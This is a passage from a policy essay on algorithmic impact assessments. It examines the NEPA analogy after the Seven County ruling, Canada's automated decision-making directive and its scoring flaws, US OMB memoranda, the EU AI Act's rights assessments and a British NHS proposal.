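Selbst writes that his hopes for leading firms may be unwarranted, and that AIAs "will likely not be effective enough to be the final word". He also takes seriously the objection that reformers may get only one chance to pass a law and so should perhaps ask for something stronger.

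### How courts made NEPA a duty to study

Congress wrote ambitious environmental goals into NEPA, but the Supreme Court declined to enforce them. In the leading case, federal officials had approved a plan for twenty blocks of Manhattan that included a high-rise with 160 apartments for low-income tenants, according to AASHTO's *Stryker’s Bay Neighborhood Council v. Karlen*. Opponents sued, and an appeals court held that the officials should have given decisive weight to environmental factors, among which it counted the crowding of low-income housing into one area. The Supreme Court reversed this decision in *Strycker's Bay Neighborhood Council, Inc. v. Karlen* (1980), holding that a court could check only that the agency had considered the environmental consequences, and could not overrule its choice.

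*Charting the Boundaries of NEPA's Substantive Mandate*, a commentary on the ruling, observed that nobody had won a case on NEPA's substance, but that plaintiffs who challenged agencies' compliance with its procedures had been extraordinarily successful. An agency that lost had to do more analysis, and the delay gave opponents leverage.

In May 2025, the Supreme Court made procedural challenges harder too. *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* concerned an 88-mile railway that would carry crude oil out of Utah's Uinta Basin. The federal board that approved it had held six public meetings, received more than 1,900 comments and produced over 3,600 pages of analysis. An appeals court found the analysis inadequate, mainly because the board had not looked closely enough at the extra drilling in the basin and refining on the Gulf Coast.

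All eight participating justices disagreed with the appeals court but split five to three on the reasons, as The Volokh Conspiracy's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope of NEPA Review* (2025) explains. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote for the majority that NEPA is "a procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and that the board did not have to study separate projects. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reached the same result on the narrower ground that the board could not lawfully reject the railway over harm that oil companies would cause. In the closing passage of his opinion, reproduced in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Kavanaugh tells courts to defer substantially to agencies on the scope and contents of an environmental impact statement. He also repeats there a 1983 ruling that people should take policy objections to "the political process, and not NEPA".

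*Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta Amidst the Devolution of Environmental Law* (Lazarus, 2025) counts eighteen NEPA cases in the Supreme Court, all of which the environmental plaintiffs lost. They had won each case in a lower court, so the Supreme Court's record understates how much the law restrained agencies. The Cato Institute, which welcomed the 2025 decision, complained that some lower courts had turned a procedural duty into a powerful tool for defeating infrastructure projects. Both accounts suggest that NEPA's force came largely from the lower courts, whose role the Supreme Court has now reduced. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* points out that even a plaintiff who proves a violation may not stop the project while the agency redoes its analysis.

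The ruling interprets NEPA and would not bind a court applying a separate AIA law. But legislators who copied NEPA's wording would invite judges to read it the same way. A city could then assess only its own use of a risk score and leave out what happens when other agencies rely on it. In 2021, Selbst worried that courts might disregard the substantive goals of an AIA law as they had NEPA's, and this was one reason he wanted concrete standards. Kavanaugh's opinion gives that advice some support by contrasting NEPA with later environmental laws that impose substantive duties. But clear wording may not be enough, because Lazarus notes that the Court has also cut back the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act in recent years.

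### From firms to public agencies

The mechanism should partly carry over to public agencies. Selbst says in a footnote that managerialism applies equally to the public sector, where agencies reinterpret policies in terms of their main mission. A police force might judge software chiefly by whether it helps solve crimes, and treat its effect on innocent people as a matter of public relations. Data & Society observed that federal agencies assess privacy largely as a risk to themselves, which fits this pattern.

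Selbst also cites Bamberger and Mulligan's comparison of how two federal agencies assessed the privacy effects of RFID chips, small tags read by radio. The assessments were vastly different, although federal law requires agencies to assess privacy and the technology was the same. This is good evidence that the organisation doing an assessment affects the result. One comparison is not enough to show that the agencies' missions caused the difference, since their staff and leadership could matter as much.

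Some of Selbst's remedies would need adjusting for public agencies. A fine on an agency comes out of public money, and an agency that does a poor assessment won't lose customers to a better agency. Agencies also buy much of their software, so a vendor may decide what to reveal before the agency decides what to write. AI Now's model addresses the vendor's discretion through contract terms and the agency's discretion through its comment and challenge steps.

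Those steps work only if somebody can reject a poor assessment. Selbst conceded, using the RFID comparison, that some assessments would be thin, but said these would not substantially comply with a law modelled on NEPA. That was a reasonable reading in 2021. Since *Seven County*, a judge following NEPA case law would start by deferring to the agency about what the assessment should contain. This resembles the last stage of Edelman's theory, except that judges would be following a rule of deference rather than mistaking paperwork for compliance.

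## What government assessment rules have shown, 2019 to 2026

Since 2019, Canada has required federal departments to assess their automated decision systems. The rules come from the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees departments' spending and management. A department must publish its assessment before it puts a system into use. The rules give the public no comment period and, unlike AI Now's proposal, no right to challenge the assessment.

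### How Canada turns answers into a level

The questionnaire has grown since Selbst wrote about it. By May 2026 it had 65 questions about risk and 41 about what the department was doing to reduce it, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. The answers about risk can add up to 169 points, and the percentage of those points scored determines which of four levels the system is placed in.

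Answers about reducing risk are worth up to 77 points, and a department's risk score falls by 15% only if it earns at least 80% of them (62 points or more). In one assessment from Public Services and Procurement Canada, the risk score was 54 and the final score was 46, which is consistent with a 15% reduction. The final score put the system at Level II. The department had earned only 37 points for reducing risk, so it presumably used an earlier questionnaire with a lower maximum.

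The level determines what the department must do next. The duties below come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since revised.

| Level | Share of maximum score | Who makes the decision | Staff training | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I: little or no impact | 0–25% | Software may decide alone | None | No special approval |
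| II: moderate | 26–50% | Software may decide alone | Written documentation | No special approval |
| III: high | 51–75% | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and courses | The department's deputy head, its top civil servant |
| IV: very high | 76–100% | A human makes the final decision | Documentation and recurring courses, with a check that staff completed them | The Treasury Board |

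From Level II upwards, the department must also tell people that it uses an automated system, analyse how the effects differ between groups, and have at least one expert review the system, or two at Level IV. The department publishes the review or a plain-language summary, but it can skip the review by publishing the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. Every level requires the department to test for bias, monitor results and tell people how they can contest a decision.

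### Where the score can mislead

The scoring has problems beyond the closed questions that Selbst criticised. The section on a system's effects, including those on rights, health and income, is worth at most 52 points, while the section on data is worth 55. A system with the worst possible score for its effects and no points elsewhere would get 31%, a "moderate" impact. This case is artificial, because a system that dangerous would also score points in other sections, but adding up such different things can still hide a severe harm, as Data & Society had warned.

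The discount matters most near the boundary between two levels. A system with a risk score of 55% would be at Level III, where a human has to make the final decision. The discount lowers the score to 47%, and the decision may then be fully automated.

A more troubling problem is that the Government of Canada tells departments to choose the lowest-scoring option for any question they cannot answer. This is cautious for questions about reducing risk, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But for questions about the risk itself, a team that looks into a possible harm and finds it can end up at a higher level, with more duties, than a team that never looked. Selbst wanted assessments to make developers think about harm early, and this rule partly rewards them for not doing so.

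Low scores have practical consequences. *Bureaucratic Silences*, a study of federal AI systems by Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026), mentions software that picks out employment insurance cases where a recalculation would change nothing. The software scored 30 points in the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results*, which put it at Level I. The department points out that officers will recalculate if a client asks about their file. But Level I doesn't require the department to tell clients about the software, so someone whose case was wrongly set aside may have no reason to ask.

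### Who checks the department's answers

The senior official in charge of the programme is responsible for the assessment. According to the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, the department also picks the expert reviewers and may choose an academic, a civil servant from elsewhere in government or a paid contractor. Under the 2023 text, these experts had to review the system but not the department's answers about it.

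The Treasury Board comes closer to what Data & Society meant by a forum, because it can impose consequences and must approve any Level IV system. But the department's own answers determine whether a system reaches Level IV. The Treasury Board's staff oversee compliance and also help departments answer the questions and publish the results. These two roles can conflict, although the arrangement isn't capture.

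The Treasury Board may penalize institutions or individuals with any measure that Canada's Financial Administration Act allows and that it considers appropriate. A person harmed by a decision can use any existing appeal against it, but the directive gives them no way to make the department redo a poor assessment.

In an early case, the Department of National Defence used AI tools in recruitment. In February 2021, Research Money's *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* reported, citing the *Globe and Mail*, that the department had done neither an algorithmic nor a privacy assessment. As in New Orleans, the public learned about the problem from a newspaper. At that point, departments had submitted only one algorithmic assessment. The directive's duty covers systems developed or bought after April 2020, so whether National Defence broke it depends partly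 on when it acquired the tools.

The government has since tried to strengthen compliance. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) proposed that a senior official approve each assessment and send the Secretariat a signed summary of how the system meets the rules. The Secretariat would publish an annual overview of these summaries. Expert reviewers would have to examine the assessment as well as the system. But the review also proposed dropping the duty to release source code, and removing the directive's section on penalties because another policy already covered them.

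At least part of this package seems to have become binding on government departments. The May 2026 instructions require departments to approve their assessments, which makes it clearer who is responsible for a false answer, though someone still has to check the answers. The instructions also refer to a second reporting duty, under the section number that officials had proposed for the compliance summary. Systems already in use had until 24 June 2026 to comply, according to *SCITUS* (2026), a framework for applying US risk-management guidance in Canada.

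### Few assessments, many systems

The number of published assessments has grown slowly. There were 18 in April 2024, when CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows* compared them with a researcher's much longer list of federal AI projects. World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put the number at 22 that August, nearly half of them from the immigration department. More have followed, including one the Government of Canada released in November 2025 for a system that helps process applications to extend study permits.

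That same month, the government launched its first public register of AI systems, with more than 400 entries from 42 institutions. *Canada launches first register of AI uses in federal government* (Government of Canada, 2025) describes entries ranging from early research to tools in full use. The register and the list of twenty-odd assessments cover different things, so the gap between their totals does not by itself show mass non-compliance.

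Das and colleagues analysed all 409 entries and found that 44% of the systems were in development and 39%, about 160 systems, were in production. Only systems in production must be assessed, and only if they help to make an administrative decision, meaning one that can affect somebody's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* excludes spam filters, for instance, and chatbots that direct people to government websites. It also excludes the Canada Revenue Agency, whose fraud-detection software is in the register, because the law that created the agency exempts it. The Armed Forces are also exempt, but National Defence is not.

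When CTV News asked about the gap, a government spokesperson said that many federal uses of AI have no direct impact on individuals or businesses. Das and colleagues' finding that 86% of the registered systems are for internal use seems to support this. But a tool that only officials use can still fall under the directive, since the guide covers any score, summary or recommendation that an officer sees while making a decision. The register includes a border agency tool that flags high-risk travellers using 28 banks of personal data, and another tool that highlights "essential details" for officers reviewing applications to hire temporary foreign workers. Both seem to fall under the directive, although a national security exemption or the April 2020 cut-off could apply.

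The immigration department's Chinook tool shows how much the cut-off matters. Officers have used it since 2018 to view summaries of visa applications, and immigration lawyers have complained about generic refusals. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reports that the department maintains Chinook is based on Microsoft Excel and isn't AI. That defence would fail under the directive, which covers any technology that assists an official's judgement. Chinook's launch date is a better defence, because a tool from 2018 needs an assessment only if the department has significantly changed it since the cut-off.

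So the two totals cannot give a compliance rate, but they suggest that the register should show, for each system, whether the duty applies and where the assessment is. The legal scholar Teresa Scassa, in *Canada's proposed AI Register*, observed that only some of the assessments were available on the government's website and suggested linking to them from the register. The government has promised a second version of the register by the end of 2026 and reported "substantial progress" in June, according to its *National Action Plan on Open Government Commitment*.

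### What applicants learn from a published assessment

The immigration department did publish an assessment of another system, which sorts temporary visa applications by risk before they reach an officer. It also published a review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. The Canadian rules require about this much openness. Das and colleagues compared the two documents with discussions on Reddit, where applicants tried to work out how the department decides.

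They found that the documents had done little to help applicants understand the process, and that applicants pieced together the likely criteria from each other's experiences. The documents described a uniform procedure, but applicants' experiences depended heavily on where they stood in the international visa system. The assessment also did not adequately capture the serious burden of waiting.

People who post about visas on Reddit are probably more anxious or dissatisfied than the average applicant, and they often can't tell whether software or an officer caused a delay. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about how well the system works, but better evidence about the limits of publishing assessments, because an assessment written for officials and auditors can be complete but of little use to the person it concerns. The register has a similar weakness. Das, Tessono and colleagues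 found that its entries rarely explained how staff were trained to interpret a system's output, and that many did not mention possible errors.

Neither study tested whether an assessment had led a department to change or abandon a system. Testing this would require comparing earlier and later designs, or similar systems with and without an assessment. Canada asks departments to complete the questionnaire at the start of the design phase and again before launch, so departments may already have a record of the earlier design, but they have to publish only the final version of the questionnaire.

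### The United States: fuller assessments that stay inside the agency

In March 2024, the White House Office of Management and Budget gave US federal agencies a comparable duty. Its memorandum M-24-10 covered AI that affected people's rights or safety. An agency had to describe the system's purpose, expected benefits, risks and data, and was not supposed to use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the risks. An office within the agency that had not helped develop the system then reviewed the documents. If the system affected people's rights, the agency also had to consult the communities concerned.

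The Trump administration replaced this memorandum in April 2025 with M-25-21, which aims to speed up the government's use of AI. The new memorandum kept the duty to assess "high-impact" systems and gave agencies a year to comply. The reviewer may still be a colleague, as long as they did not work on the system, and an official must sign to accept the risk. The memorandum weakened the duty to consult, so agencies are now expected to seek feedback from users and the public where appropriate.

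Under both memoranda, an agency's own chief AI officer can waive a requirement for a particular system, for example if meeting the requirement would seriously impede the agency's work. The agency reports the waiver to the budget office and publishes a summary. It also publishes a yearly inventory of its AI uses, but neither memorandum requires it to publish its assessments.

The American assessment is closer than Canada's to the written explanation Selbst wanted, and it has an internal reviewer at a stage where Canada relies on a score. But few people outside the agency will read it, whereas a Canadian applicant can look up a department's answers and dispute them in public.

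### Europe's new duty and a British alternative

Article 27 of the European Union's AI Act requires public bodies and some private firms to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. They must notify a national regulator of the results. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these requirements, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems of this kind until December 2027 at the latest.

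Privacy professionals, who already carry out Europe's data protection assessments, disagree about how much the Act will change. *The State of the Practice in Privacy Impact Assessments* (2026) is based on interviews with 24 of them, 20 of whom discussed the Act's potential effect. Two expected no additional effect, and several worried about the difficulty of doing another assessment. One doubted that an assessor could find out "what's actually going on and how decisions are made" inside an AI system. Another welcomed more assessments because, in this person's experience, people in IT are "extremely reluctant" to do the right thing. The sample is small, and these are predictions by people whose own workload the Act could affect.

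A 2022 British proposal dealt more directly with self-assessment. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research organisation, designed an AIA for companies and researchers who wanted to use scans from a planned National Health Service (NHS) image collection. Applicants would write down the possible effects of their project, discuss them with patients in a workshop and revise the assessment. A separate committee would then decide whether to give them the data. The NHS announced that it would pilot the process.

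The applicant still does the first assessment, but a committee independent of the applicant judges it and can withhold data the applicant needs. AI Now's proposal had no such committee. The arrangement is harder to copy when a police force or visa office already holds the data and can build the system itself. A legislature would then have to give the committee control over something else, such as funding or permission to launch.

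By then, AI Now had begun to look beyond assessments. *Algorithmic Accountability: Moving Beyond Audits*, a chapter of its 2023 report on the power of technology companies, warned that audits and similar evaluations could strengthen the industry's position and distract from stronger regulation. It also raised the concern that they left too much of the work of proving harm to the people affected. It favoured firm legal limits and rules that make companies show their products are safe. The chapter mainly concerned private industry, whereas the 2018 proposal was for public agencies, so the later argument is a change of priorities more than a retraction.
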